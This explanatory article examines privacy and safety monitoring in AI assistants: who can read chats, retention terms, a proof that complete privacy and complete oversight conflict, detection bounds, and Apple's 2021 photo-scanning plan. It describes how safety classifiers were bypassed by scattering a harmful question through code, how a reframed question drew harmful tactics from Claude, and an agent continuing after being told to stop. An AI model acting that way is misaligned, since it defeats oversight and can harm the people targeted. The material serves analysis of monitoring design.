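# Privacy and safety monitoring in AI assistants: why complete privacy and complete central oversight cannot coexist

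## How an AI assistant handles a conversation and who can read it

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a program that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. It uses a large language model, a statistical model that generates text piece by piece. The model usually runs in a data center rather than on the user's phone or laptop, so the company that operates the service, here called the provider, receives what people type. Much of this is private or confidential, such as medical worries, legal trouble or an employer's plans. A small number of people ask for help with fraud or violence.

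A provider can find harmful use only if some information about the conversation reaches it. The provider's view is everything it can observe: the conversation text, metadata such as login times and network addresses, automated flags and stored logs. A wider view makes misuse easier to find, but it also exposes more about the great majority of users, who have done nothing wrong.

### The path of a message

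Suppose someone types a question about an unpaid tax bill into an assistant on their phone. Before sending the message, the phone encrypts it, usually with Transport Layer Security (TLS), so that only a computer with the right key can read it. The Wi-Fi router and the internet service provider carry the message but cannot read it.

An eavesdropper can still learn something from the encrypted traffic. Assistants usually send a reply in small chunks as the model generates it, and the sizes and timing of the encrypted chunks form a pattern. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) showed across 28 models that this pattern can reveal the topic of a conversation. Microsoft's blog post on the work, also titled *Whisper Leak* (2025), describes the method in more detail. The researchers mixed 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is ever legal with 11,716 unrelated questions,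 then trained a classifier to tell the two groups apart from the encrypted traffic alone. For many models it scored above 98%, where 100% would mean catching every target conversation with no false alarms. The researchers also projected that if only one conversation in 10,000 concerned the topic, an eavesdropper could still catch 5 to 50% of those conversations for many models with no false alarms, though they caution that real traffic may differ from their test data. OpenAI, Mistral, Microsoft and xAI have since added protections. OpenAI's version adds random text of varying length to each chunk to hide its true size.

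TLS protects the message only until it reaches a computer that holds the key, and that computer may not belong to the provider. OpenAI's *Sub-processor list* includes Cloudflare, a content delivery network, which receives web traffic close to the user and passes it on. When business customers ask for processing in the United States or Europe, OpenAI has Cloudflare decrypt their requests inside that region.

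The text then goes to the machines that run the model, many of which providers rent. Microsoft, CoreWeave, Oracle, Google and Amazon all host OpenAI's business products, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, also uses several cloud companies. Providers encrypt what they store on disk. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* specifies AES-256, a standard cipher. But a model can ordinarily process only readable text, so the question about the tax bill is unencrypted in the rented machine's memory while the model computes an answer. During that time, contracts and access controls are the main protections against the cloud host's employees reading it.

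Automated review happens at about the same time. A safety classifier scores prompts or responses for signs of harmful use. A request for a letter from an invented law firm, for example, might score high for fraud and low for violence. OpenAI runs such tools on prompts, replies and uploads in ChatGPT, according to its *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*. The software can do this without anyone reading the conversation, but it needs access to the text.

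Human review means that a person reads the flagged content. If a classifier flags a chat that seems to describe a planned attack, a trained reviewer may open it to judge whether the user is serious or is writing a thriller. Providers differ in when they allow this:

- OpenAI lets authorized staff and contractors open ChatGPT content for four reasons: to investigate abuse or a security incident, to provide support, to handle legal matters, and to improve its models unless the user has opted out. It logs every access. For some business products, outside firms such as TaskUs and Accenture also moderate samples of flagged content.
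- Anthropic by default bars employees from Claude conversations unless the user consents while giving feedback, or its Trust & Safety team needs to enforce the company's usage policy.
- Google has people read a subset of Gemini chats to improve its services as well as to enforce its rules. It disconnects the chats from the user's account before contractors receive them, as Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* explains.

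Courts and police are the last who may read a conversation, and what they can obtain depends on what the provider still holds. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* allows the company to disclose data to meet a legal obligation, or if it decides in its "sole discretion" that someone has broken its terms or the law. A subpoena can extend how long the company keeps data, and a court can order a provider to keep chats it would otherwise delete, as one did in OpenAI's dispute with The New York Times. If someone uses a work account, their employer's administrators may also be able to open their chats.

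### Why an assistant differs from a messaging app

WhatsApp and Signal use end-to-end encryption, in which only the endpoints of a conversation hold the keys, so the company that carries a message cannot read it. If Alice writes "see you at six" to Bob, the company's servers pass along scrambled data that only Bob's phone can decrypt.

The guarantee of end-to-end encryption covers anything derived from a message as well as the message itself, according to *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues, 2025). The company should be unable to tell which letter the message begins with or whether it contains a particular word. In the formal definition, an adversary who knows only the message's length and has realistic computing power cannot guess any function of its content noticeably better than by chance.

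When an assistant takes Bob's place, the recipient is a computer that the provider controls, and it has to process the words to answer them. Knodel and colleagues therefore do not count the provider of a cloud assistant as a third party when a user queries the assistant directly. Even if the encryption works perfectly, the provider has readable text because it is one end of the conversation. OpenAI's *Security & privacy* promises encryption "in transit between you and OpenAI". This keeps outsiders on the network from reading a chat, but it does not technically prevent OpenAI from reading it.

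Running the model on the user's own device narrows the provider's access, but phones can handle only fairly small models. Apple's main on-device language model has about three billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine a model's output), while the largest commercial models may have trillions. Fully homomorphic encryption also narrows the provider's access, by allowing computation on data while it stays encrypted. However, it is far slower than ordinary encryption, which is a serious problem because language models need so much computation.

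The more practical option today is a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated part of a computer designed so that the machine's operator cannot read its memory. The user's device encrypts the question so that only the TEE can decrypt it. The model runs inside the TEE, which encrypts the answer before sending it back. Apple's Private Cloud Compute works similarly for requests that are too hard for an iPhone. Confer, an assistant whose operator cannot read the chats, also uses this kind of hardware.

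Users need a reason to believe that the sealed machine runs the software the company promised, not a version that copies every chat. Remote attestation is meant to provide one by having the hardware produce a signed proof of which software is running inside the TEE. A phone could compare that proof with a published list of approved versions and refuse to send anything if they do not match. Apple publishes each production version of its Private Cloud Compute software in a tamper-resistant log that outsiders can check.

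A TEE still gives weaker protection than well-tested encryption. Its security depends on how the chip was designed and made, and on everyone who handled it. Knodel and colleagues point to a history of practical attacks on these chips, including some that no known technique can fully prevent. They conclude that companies should not present TEEs as interchangeable with end-to-end encryption.

### What providers keep, and for how long

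The main consumer assistants do not seal off their conversations in this way, so the retention period is what matters for their users. The terms below come from OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and Google's privacy notice, as of late 2026.

| | OpenAI's ChatGPT | Anthropic's Claude | Google's Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chats | In the account until the user deletes them | In the account; the user can delete them at any time | Automatic deletion after 18 months, adjustable to 3 months, 36 months or never |
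| After the user deletes a chat | Erasure within 30 days, with security and legal exceptions | Erasure within 30 days, with exceptions for legal duties and policy violations | Chats that human reviewers have read remain for up to 3 years |
| Private mode | Temporary chats: up to 30 days, for safety purposes | Incognito chats: no use for training | Temporary chats: 72 hours |
| Flagged content | Possible longer retention after a ban, with no fixed limit | Text for up to 2 years, classifier scores for up to 7 | Up to 3 years if a person has reviewed it |

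If users allow Anthropic to train on their chats, the company may keep that data, stripped of identifying details, for up to five years.

Turning off training, or opening a temporary chat, changes what the provider may use to build its next model, but safety monitoring continues. Google says that even with its Keep Activity setting off, it still uses chats to protect itself, its users and the public, "including with help from human reviewers". Anthropic may still have the classifier's score for a flagged Claude chat five years after deleting the text, and without the text neither the company nor the user could check whether the classifier was right.

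Businesses get different terms, especially if they use the application programming interface (API), which lets a company connect its own software to a model. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs of API use for up to 30 days, and these can include prompts, responses and classifier results. Anthropic likewise deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days, according to its *How long do you store my organization's data?*, although the two-year and seven-year periods also apply to flagged business content. OpenAI does not train on business data unless the customer opts in, whereas consumers have to opt out.

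Some business customers can obtain zero data retention (ZDR), under which the provider discards prompts and responses after processing them. If a hospital sent in a patient's record for a summary, for example, the provider would store neither the record nor the summary. Customers need the provider's approval for ZDR, and OpenAI makes them responsible for ensuring that their own users follow its rules.

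Zero data retention (ZDR) has exceptions. US law requires providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material, so OpenAI keeps images that its systems flag as such, according to its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers, and since June 2026 has required even ZDR customers to accept retention if they want its strongest models. ZDR is also a commitment only about what happens after processing. The provider's machines still handle readable text while they process a request, and the customer has to trust the provider to delete it afterward.

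### Refusing, detecting and acting

For questions of privacy, it helps to separate an assistant's "safeguards" into three things a provider may do.

An AI assistant can refuse a request, either because the model declines to answer or because a filter blocks the reply. The refusal happens within the conversation and requires no lasting record, so even a sealed assistant such as Confer could run a model that refuses. But a refused user loses very little. They can rephrase the question, split it into innocent-looking parts or try another assistant, and nobody will notice the attempts.

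Safety monitoring can detect a harmful user, which means concluding that a particular person or account is probably misusing the assistant. This requires information to leave the conversation and reach the provider. Sometimes one message is enough, but often the provider needs cross-session detection, which analyzes many requests, sessions or accounts together.

The provider can also act on the detection by banning the account, alerting someone or reporting the user to the police. To ban someone, it must be able to link the flag to an account. To report someone, it generally needs a name or another identifier, plus enough content to persuade the police that the threat is real. It may share less with people other than the police. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* explains that parents with linked accounts may receive a notice when a teenager shows signs of acute distress, but cannot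 read the conversations.

Refusing a request and detecting misuse can happen separately. A model may answer twenty requests that each look harmless, and the provider may detect the scam only afterwards. The model may also refuse a request without looking at who sent it. A false positive is a harmless user or conversation that the system flags as harmful. The harm it does grows with the severity of the response, from annoying a novelist with an unnecessary refusal to seriously wronging them with an unnecessary police visit.

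### The harms that providers look for

How much a provider has to see depends heavily on what it is looking for. Known images of child sexual abuse are technically the simplest to detect. Software computes a short fingerprint, or hash, of an uploaded file and compares it with the hashes of known images. New images will not match, so OpenAI also uses a classifier from Thorn, a child-safety organization, according to its *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025).

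Planned violence and self-harm require more judgment. The same sentence can come from someone in danger, a worried relative or a screenwriter, and the difference may show only in the rest of the conversation. OpenAI keeps its criteria for referring threats to the police flexible because a user may never mention the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioral experts advise on difficult cases, and all these judgments depend on someone being able to read the chat.

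Individual messages in a fraud often look ordinary, such as a flirtatious text or a formal letter. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts belonging to romance scammers and to people posing as law firms and US officials (Insurance Journal, *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers*, 2026). The bans also covered influence operations, including a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister. Many of these users combined ChatGPT with social media accounts and other tools, so their chats contained only part of the evidence.

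Cyberattacks and work on biological weapons raise a similar problem with higher stakes. Security professionals look for software flaws every day, and biologists study dangerous microbes for good reasons. OpenAI warns that bad actors may disguise a threat as routine research, probe its safeguards repeatedly or coordinate across several accounts. A system that scores each request separately and then discards it would have difficulty detecting these tactics.

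When someone breaks into an account, the user is the victim and has good reason to want monitoring, because the intruder can read the entire saved history. The useful evidence is mostly metadata, such as a login from an unusual place, so a provider can often detect the intrusion without reading any conversations.

The newest concern is that an assistant may go beyond its instructions even when no malicious person is involved. Assistants increasingly work as agents, using software tools and carrying out long tasks with little supervision. An agent might, for example, continue to act after the user has told it to stop. The user's messages would look innocent in that case, so a monitor would need the record of the agent's actions to find the problem. If the agent works inside a company, that record can include the company's files, code and email.

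## Why no design gives both complete privacy and complete oversight

A provider that learns nothing about its users' conversations cannot tell which ones are harmful. A precise version of this claim shows that better technology cannot remove the conflict between privacy and oversight, and lets us calculate how much detection a given level of privacy allows.

### The proof

Suppose one person asks an assistant how to poison a relative without getting caught, and another asks the same assistant for a soup recipe.

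Complete privacy means that the provider's view is the same whether the user asks the soup question or the poisoning question. The view can depend on chance, for instance if the software adds random padding to messages, so "the same" means that each possible observation is equally likely in both cases. If the soup question has a 3% chance of producing a certain log entry, so does the poisoning question. *SoK* (Scheffler and Mayer, 2023), a survey of ways to moderate encrypted content, uses a similar standard, calling a system fully client private if it moderates content without giving the provider or any other third party new information.

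Complete oversight means that some test, applied to the provider's view, flags every harmful conversation and no harmless ones. A test is any rule that uses the view to decide whether to flag a conversation, so a keyword list, a human reviewer and an AI classifier all count.

The two definitions contradict each other:

1. Suppose an assistant offers both complete privacy and complete oversight.
2. Because oversight is complete, the test flags the poisoning question 100% of the time and the soup question 0% of the time.
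3. The test can use only the provider's view. Because privacy is complete, every view is equally likely for both questions, so the test must flag both equally often.
4. The two rates cannot be both equal and different, so no such assistant can exist.

The provider could still flag everyone, or a random 5% of users, but the flags would carry no information about who is dangerous. A more capable AI model would not help, because the argument applies to every possible test. Real encryption hides content only from adversaries with realistic computing power, so in practice the flag rates for dangerous and harmless users may differ by a negligible amount.

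Statisticians faced a similar problem decades ago. Tore Dalenius wanted published statistics to reveal nothing new about any individual, and Cynthia Dwork later proved that this is impossible. *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI* (2026) explains that useful analysis always reveals some information.

The proof covers only what reaches the provider from the conversation, so a victim or a bank may still report a crime. In a messaging app, the person who receives a threat can also report it, but an assistant's user is usually the only human in the chat. If someone uses an assistant to write a scam letter, the victim sees the letter but may never learn that an assistant helped.

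Few products offer complete privacy in this strict sense, because an assistant that hides the text of conversations may still reveal login times and message lengths.

### How much detection partial privacy allows

Most designs reveal something, so it helps to know how much detection is possible when the two views differ slightly. A detector's true-positive rate is the share of harmful conversations it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless ones it flags.

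One measure of the difference between the views is total variation distance. Take any set of possible views, and compare how likely a harmful conversation and a harmless one are to produce a view in that set. The distance, d, is the largest gap for any set. It is 0 if the views are identical and 1 if it is always possible to tell them apart. Every detector amounts to a choice of which views to flag, so its two rates cannot differ by more than this gap:

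true-positive rate − false-positive rate ≤ d

The limit is exact because, according to *Total Variation Meets Differential Privacy* (2023), keeping the distance within d is equivalent to ensuring that no test can exceed it.

If d is 0.1 and the provider accepts a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it can catch at most 10.1% of harmful conversations. Even at this small distance, some conversations can be fully exposed. For example, an assistant that sends the provider the full text of one conversation in ten, chosen at random, and nothing from the others has a distance of 0.1. A perfect reader would catch 10% of the harmful conversations with no false positives, but one harmless conversation in ten would lose all its privacy.

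Differential privacy is stricter because it limits the ratio between the probabilities rather than the difference. With parameter epsilon (ε), no observation can be more than exp(ε) times as likely for one conversation as for another, where exp(ε) is 2.718... raised to the power ε. The assistant that sends out one conversation in ten fails this requirement for every value of ε, because an observation containing the soup recipe could never have come from the poisoning question.

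If a provider applies differential privacy to its view of each user, every detector must satisfy:

true-positive rate ≤ exp(ε) × false-positive rate

*Empirical Auditing of Edge-Private Graph Generators* (2026) states the same inequality for data about networks. In *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013) proved that differential privacy is equivalent to a pair of limits on false alarms and missed detections, so guaranteeing privacy means limiting detection.

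With ε equal to 1, a common example of fairly strong privacy, exp(ε) is about 2.72, so a provider that accepts 0.1% false positives can detect at most about 0.27% of harmful users. Catching 99% of them at the same false-positive rate requires an ε of at least 6.9. Some observations could then be 990 times as likely for one user as for another, which gives users very little privacy.

The choice of measure matters most when false positives have to be rare. *Closed-Form Noise Calibration Against Membership Inference for Random-Allocation DP-SGD* (2026) gives an example from the different problem of working out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a total variation limit of 0.10 allows a true-positive rate of up to 10.1%. A more detailed measure of the same system showed that the true-positive rate could not actually reach 1%.

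These limits apply to everything the provider sees about a user, so they loosen as the provider combines weak evidence across requests. Kairouz and colleagues note that ten releases, each with an ε of 1, may together guarantee only an ε of 10.

Differential privacy works much better for counting people than for identifying them, so it suits usage statistics. *Differentially Private Analysis of Outliers* (2015) calls privacy protection and the search for unusual individuals "intrinsically conflicting tasks", and proposes publishing the number of outliers instead. With such a count, a provider could learn that questions about poisoning had doubled this month, but not who asked them.

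### Why a good detector still flags mostly harmless people

Now suppose the provider gives up strong privacy and scores everything. OpenAI had more than a billion active users by July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). Assume an assistant has a billion users, 1,000 of whom are dangerous, and that its detector catches 99% of the dangerous users and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others.

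The detector flags 990 of the 1,000 dangerous users. It also flags 0.1% of the other 999,999,000 people, or about a million. Only about one flag in 1,000 is correct, even though the detector is rarely wrong about any given person.

The table shows how the result changes with the assumptions. The last row uses the most accurate detector that differential privacy with an ε of 1 would allow at that false-positive rate.

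| Detector | Dangerous users flagged | Harmless users flagged | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% detection, 1% false positives | 990 | 10 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| 99% detection, 0.1% false positives | 990 | 1 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| 99% detection, 0.0001% false positives | 990 | 1,000 | 1 in 2 |
| 0.27% detection, 0.1% false positives | 2 or 3 | 1 million | 1 in 370,000 |

For half the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate has to fall to about one in a million. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) makes the same argument about software that looks for computer break-ins. Break-ins are so rare compared with ordinary activity that the false-alarm rate, rather than the detection rate, limits how useful the software is.

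The assumption of 0.1% is reasonable for current systems. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are filters that block help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, among other things. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports that a new version flagged 0.05% of real traffic, down from 0.38% for an earlier one. These rates are per exchange, and a regular user has many exchanges. If all the flags were mistakes and fell at random, someone with 1,000 exchanges would have about a 39% chance of at least one flag at the 0.05% rate.

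False flags are a much smaller problem for some harms than for others. In the research that Scheffler and Mayer surveyed, exact matching against a list of known files had a false-positive rate of roughly 1 in 10^38, so a billion users would produce essentially no false flags. Machine learning classifiers typically had a rate of 1 to 10%. A provider can therefore look for known abuse images with little risk to innocent people, but searching for signs of a planned attack is far harder.

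Human review is the usual way to sort correct flags from mistaken ones. If reviewers spend ten minutes on each flag in the 0.1% example, the work takes about 167,000 hours, or more than 90 people working full time for a year. On average, they would read about 1,000 harmless chats for each dangerous one, and might well start to miss the dangerous ones.

A second classifier could reduce the reviewers' workload. If it kept 99% of the correct flags and only 1% of the false ones, they would have about 980 dangerous users and 10,000 harmless ones to examine. But these figures depend on the two classifiers making independent mistakes, and both could easily flag a realistic murder scene in a novel.

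Almost all the people whose chats a reviewer opens are harmless. They are unlikely to be a random sample of users, since crime writers, security researchers and people in distress are more likely than others to use alarming language. Some flags are pointless even when the request is harmful. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) found in its tests that monitors flag many users whose request the model was about to decline anyway. In a real product, a human reviewer could be sent a conversation in which the user received no harmful help.

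Still, 99.9% of harmless users in the example are never flagged. Whether opening a million chats is acceptable depends mainly on what the dangerous users would have done. Many people would accept it to stop 990 mass killings, but probably not to stop 990 spammers.

### Attempts to get around the proof

Several designs seem to offer both privacy and oversight. Each of them gives up some of one or the other.

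**A sealed classifier that only refuses.** Suppose a classifier runs inside the same sealed hardware as the model, blocks the answer to the poisoning question, and sends nothing to the provider. This can prevent harm with complete privacy, as long as the designers hide the fact that a refusal occurred. Refusals are often short, so the length of an encrypted reply could reveal one.

This design provides prevention without oversight. The provider cannot ban the user, warn the relative or find out that the classifier has stopped working. Cunningham and colleagues found weaknesses by asking people to attack the system. Some attackers hid a harmful question in fragments scattered through computer code, then had the model reassemble it. A provider could run the same tests on its own copy of a sealed assistant, but it would not see the tricks that real users discover.

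A provider that relies on prevention may also have to refuse more. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to a less capable model, knowing this would frustrate legitimate researchers. Anthropic calls this kind of caution a "safety margin", meaning that it lets its classifiers block some harmless requests so that it can be more confident of catching harmful ones. Fable 5 was not a sealed assistant, and Anthropic had other safeguards. A provider that could not detect misuse afterward would have an even stronger reason to block widely.

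The sealed classifier could instead send the provider a single bit, 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. This exposes far less than the full text, but it still breaks complete privacy. If the classifier catches 99% of harmful conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones, the total variation distance between the bit's distributions for harmful and harmless conversations is 0.989, close to the maximum of 1. The provider would learn almost nothing about a user's health or marriage, but it would come close to learning whether they asked for help with a crime.

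Scheffler and Mayer call this partial client privacy. The system keeps every conversation confidential except those in a defined class. A false positive is a harmless message whose confidentiality the system breaks by mistake. The provider learns only that a conversation belongs to the class, so it cannot check whether the flag is correct. The provider could ban all one million people in the earlier example or ask to see the text. Providers whose products send out narrow safety signals face the same choice.

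Adding noise to the bit protects users but makes the detector too inaccurate to be useful. Suppose the classifier is perfect, and the software reports its result correctly 73% of the time and reverses it 27% of the time. This satisfies differential privacy with an ε of 1. The provider would receive flags for 73% of dangerous users, but also for about 270 million harmless ones. The gap of 46 percentage points between the flag rates for dangerous and harmless users is the largest that this level of privacy allows, according to a formula in *Picture the Epsilon* (2026).

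**The provider may be able to change the flagging rule or keep it secret.** What a one-bit flag reveals about a chat depends on the rule that produces it. If the provider can replace "asks about poison" with "criticizes the government", users have to judge their privacy by every rule it could install, not just the current one. The provider can also learn more by applying a series of rules to the same stored chat. The answers to 20 well-chosen yes-or-no questions could in principle single out that chat from a million others.

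There are good reasons to keep some rules secret. Child-safety groups do not publish their lists of known abuse images, because offenders could use them to avoid detection. But users then cannot easily check that the lists contain only such images. Scheffler and Mayer warn that a corrupt rule could make an encrypted service no more private than an unencrypted one. Even a filter that reports nothing carries some risk, because a small code change could make it send its results to the provider.

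In *Privacy for the Protected (Only)* (2015), Kearns, Roth and colleagues proposed a form of differential privacy that protects everyone except the people an investigator is looking for. They argue that the ordinary version, which protects everyone equally, is "incompatible" with finding targets such as terrorists.

The method searches a network of contacts, such as phone records. It starts with a known target, ranks other people by how closely they are connected to known targets, and investigates those ranked highest. It adds random noise to part of the ranking to limit how much the final list of targets reveals about any innocent person's contacts. In experiments on two large social networks, this search found almost as many targets as one without the noise.

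But the investigator has all the contact data from the start, and has to examine some innocent people to find out that they are innocent. The noise protects these people from outsiders who see the list of targets or what happens to the people on it. An assistant built this way could keep the public from learning about a harmless user's chats, but the provider would still have access to them.

### The same words from a defender and an attacker

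Even a provider that reads every word cannot achieve complete oversight, because it cannot always tell from the words what the user intends. A nurse may ask which common medicines are deadly in combination in order to protect a patient, and a poisoner may ask the same question in the same words. If the provider sees only the text, the original proof applies again, and any test must flag both people or neither.

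Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, give an everyday example. When they told Claude Opus 5.5 that they wanted to make a coworker unhappy and asked for strategies, it refused. They then said they suspected a coworker of planning this against them and asked what strategies to expect. Claude provided a list, which anyone who wants to upset a coworker could also get by asking the second question.

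It might seem that a sufficiently clever answer could help only the honest user. To test this idea, Mattsson and colleagues modeled a conflict in which an AI gives the same advice to a defender and an attacker, and anything the defender gains is the attacker's loss. They proved that the following three properties cannot all hold:

- The AI always gives the defender enough information to work out the best defense.
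- In at least one case, the attacker does not learn enough to work out the best attack.
- The AI cannot tell the two apart, and both can read its advice.

The proof relies on the fact that an attacker can work out its best strategy from the defender's. For example, if an AI explains how best to divide guards among several buildings, an attacker can use the plan to work out which buildings to attack. In the mathematical model, this requires only solving a set of linear equations, which under standard assumptions is much easier than finding the best attack from scratch. The result assumes that the attacker has at least as much computing power as the defender.

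In one of their simpler examples, two rivals each search one of two places for a treasure, and share it if they both find it. Without advice, each gets half on average. If only one rival, the defender, learns where the treasure is, the defender's average share rises to three quarters. If both learn, it falls back to half, so public advice does not help the defender.

Real conflicts are usually less symmetrical, and a careful answer can sometimes favor the defender. Mattsson and colleagues construct another game in which revealing only part of the truth helps the defender but not the attacker. When they asked Claude for an answer that would help only a sincere person, it suggested keeping notes and talking to a trusted colleague. This advice is little use to a bully, but it may also help the victim less than a full list of tactics would.

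A provider can tell defenders from attackers more reliably if it learns who its users are. OpenAI verifies security professionals through a program called Trusted Access for Cyber. In an example from OpenAI, someone asks for code that exploits a known flaw in web software. By default, GPT-5.5 either flags the chat or offers safer help, such as a tool for checking whether a system is vulnerable. If the user is in the program, GPT-5.5 writes a working demonstration of the attack. In a statement quoted by TechRound, OpenAI said that "risk isn't defined by the model alone" but also depends on the user.

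Verifying users improves detection but reduces privacy, since the provider then knows the user's identity as well as the text. Verification is also hard to combine with zero data retention. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* notes that OpenAI's more permissive models may come with limits on zero data retention, especially when customers use them through another company's platform, where OpenAI knows less about who is using them and why.

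Even this extra information is not conclusive. An attacker could invent a plausible history or behave well for months before asking for what they really want, and an honest security researcher could later turn to crime.

### Privacy as a form of safety

Privacy also protects people from serious harm. If a provider cannot read a conversation, neither can a hacker who breaks into its servers, an employee who wants to spy on a former partner, or a government that demands the provider's records. A log that helps the provider find one poisoner may also contain the plans of thousands of people trying to leave violent homes.

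Knodel and colleagues point out that widespread encryption also protects people who never think about it. If only dissidents and journalists used private services, using one would attract suspicion, but they are harder to pick out when everyone does. An assistant that offered privacy only to users who requested it would lose much of this benefit.

Privacy may also encourage people to ask for help. *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, by OpenAI's chief executive (Altman, 2025), compares sensitive chats to conversations with doctors and lawyers, which the law protects because society benefits when people can speak openly. Someone who is ashamed of a drinking problem, or frightened by their own violent thoughts, may say nothing about it if they expect a stranger to read the chat.

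None of this proves that privacy prevents more harm than monitoring does. The harms are hard to compare because a breach could hurt millions slightly and a few severely, while one undetected biological attack could kill a great many people. de Mello Barreto (2025), in *Balancing Safety and Privacy*, takes both dangers seriously and argues that government-mandated monitoring should focus on the most catastrophic misuse, particularly biological weapons and attacks on critical infrastructure.

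### Designs between the two extremes

The proof rules out having complete privacy and complete oversight together, but it does not show that a compromise is bad. Kearns and colleagues criticize debates that treat privacy as a failure unless it protects everyone, and people can make the same mistake about oversight. A detector that finds only 40% of the people planning an attack could still save many lives.

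De Mello Barreto sketches one such compromise. Automated systems would scan only for a few predefined signs of catastrophic misuse, and the law would forbid providers from passing on unflagged conversations in bulk. It would also limit how long providers could keep the data and bar the police from using it to pursue lesser crimes. Users could sue if someone improperly accessed or shared their data. These rules would not make the scans more accurate, so some harmless people would still be flagged, but they would limit what could happen to those people afterward.

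Altman describes a different compromise. OpenAI was developing features to keep conversations private even from its own employees, while automated systems would continue to check for serious misuse. Human reviewers might still see the most serious cases, such as threats to someone's life or a potential massive cyberattack. Because of these exceptions, which Altman acknowledges, the design doesn't meet the strict definition of complete privacy. But someone asking about a soup recipe could have much more privacy than on a service whose staff can open any chat.

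## Apple's 2021 plan to check photos on the phone

In August 2021 Apple announced a system that would find customers who stored known images of child sexual abuse, without Apple learning anything about other people's photos. It postponed the system a month later and cancelled it in December 2022, without ever switching it on. The plan is still the best-documented attempt to detect illegal content without reading everyone's data, because Apple published the design in detail and outside experts published similarly detailed criticisms.

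The plan relied on client-side scanning, which means checking content on the user's device before the device encrypts or sends it. Companies that look for abuse images usually do so on their servers, after users upload files. Apple wanted iPhones to do the first part of the check on photos being uploaded to iCloud, its online storage service. If the owner had turned off iCloud Photos, the phone would not check any photos.

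### How the system worked

Suppose someone photographs their garden, and their phone is about to store the picture in iCloud. Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021) and the longer *Security Threat Model Review* (Apple, 2021) describe what the phone and Apple's servers would do:

1. Before any of this, child-safety organizations give Apple the hashes of known abuse images. One of them is the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). Apple encrypts the list so that users cannot read it, and includes it in the phone's operating system.
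2. The phone computes a perceptual hash of the garden photo with an algorithm called NeuralHash. An ordinary hash changes completely if a single pixel changes, but a perceptual hash should stay the same if someone crops the picture, resizes it or makes it black and white.
3. The phone compares this hash with the encrypted list through private set intersection, a cryptographic method for finding what two lists have in common without revealing the rest. The phone itself does not learn whether the photo matched.
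4. The phone puts the encrypted result into a "safety voucher", along with the hash and a reduced version of the photo, and uploads the voucher with the picture.
5. Apple's servers try to open the vouchers. They succeed only with vouchers for matching photos, and only if the account has more than a certain number of matches.
6. The servers check the opened pictures with a second, different hash. If they still match, an Apple reviewer looks at them. If the reviewer sees child abuse, Apple disables the account and reports the user to NCMEC.

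The voucher for the garden photo would stay sealed forever.

The threshold in step 5 depends on threshold secret sharing, which splits a key into pieces called shares. For a threshold of two, the secret can be the point where a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each share is another point on that line. Two shares are enough to find the secret, but one reveals nothing, because lines through it can cross the axis anywhere. Curves allow higher thresholds. Apple gives the example of a secret split into 1,000 shares with a threshold of ten, where any ten shares recover the secret and nine reveal nothing. In Apple's system, each matching photo supplied one share. Decentralized Thoughts' *The Private Set Intersection (PSI) Protocol of the Apple CSAM Detection System* (2021) describes the result as a new variant of private set intersection, which reveals the matches only if there are enough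 of them.

Apple also wanted to avoid knowing how many matches an account had below the threshold, so the phone would replace some real vouchers with fake ones containing only noise, which the servers could not tell apart from real ones. An account with five abuse images would look the same to Apple as an account with none. This would protect innocent users from accidental matches, but it would also leave Apple unable to do anything about the five images.

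### The threshold of 30

Apple planned to start with a threshold of 30 images. It had tested NeuralHash on 100 million photos that did not show child abuse and found three false matches. In a separate test on about 500,000 pictures of adult pornography, it found none. To be cautious, Apple assumed the real error rate could be as high as one in a million photos, about 30 times the rate it had measured. It then chose the threshold so that the chance of wrongly flagging any given account would be below one in a trillion.

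If the system had acted on single matches instead of using a threshold of 30, it could have flagged millions of innocent people. At the assumed error rate, someone with 10,000 photos would have about a 1% chance of at least one false match. If the errors are independent, even someone with a million photos would have less than a 1 in 10^32 chance of reaching 30 false matches.

However, the threshold would also have protected someone with 20 known abuse images. And because the list contained only known images, the system could not have found people making new ones.

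### The case for the plan

Apple defended the plan mainly by comparing it with cloud scanning, where a company's software examines every photo on its servers. Under Apple's plan, the company would learn about someone's photos only if they had a collection of known abuse images, and then only about the matching ones.

Child-safety groups have continued to defend this kind of matching. In November 2025 the UK's Internet Watch Foundation, which maintains a list of known abuse images, wrote that the technology is effective, already in use and protective of privacy, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). Known abuse images are unusually well suited to automated detection. Possessing them is a crime in many countries whatever the owner intends, so a reviewer rarely has to guess what an image means.

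Such systems seem able to find many cases. Facebook alone reported more than 20 million suspected cases in the United States in a single year, according to *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), a critique of client-side scanning by 14 security experts. But the paper also notes that nobody publishes proper figures on how many reports lead to investigations or convictions, so it is hard to say how many children Apple's system would have protected.

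### False matches made on purpose

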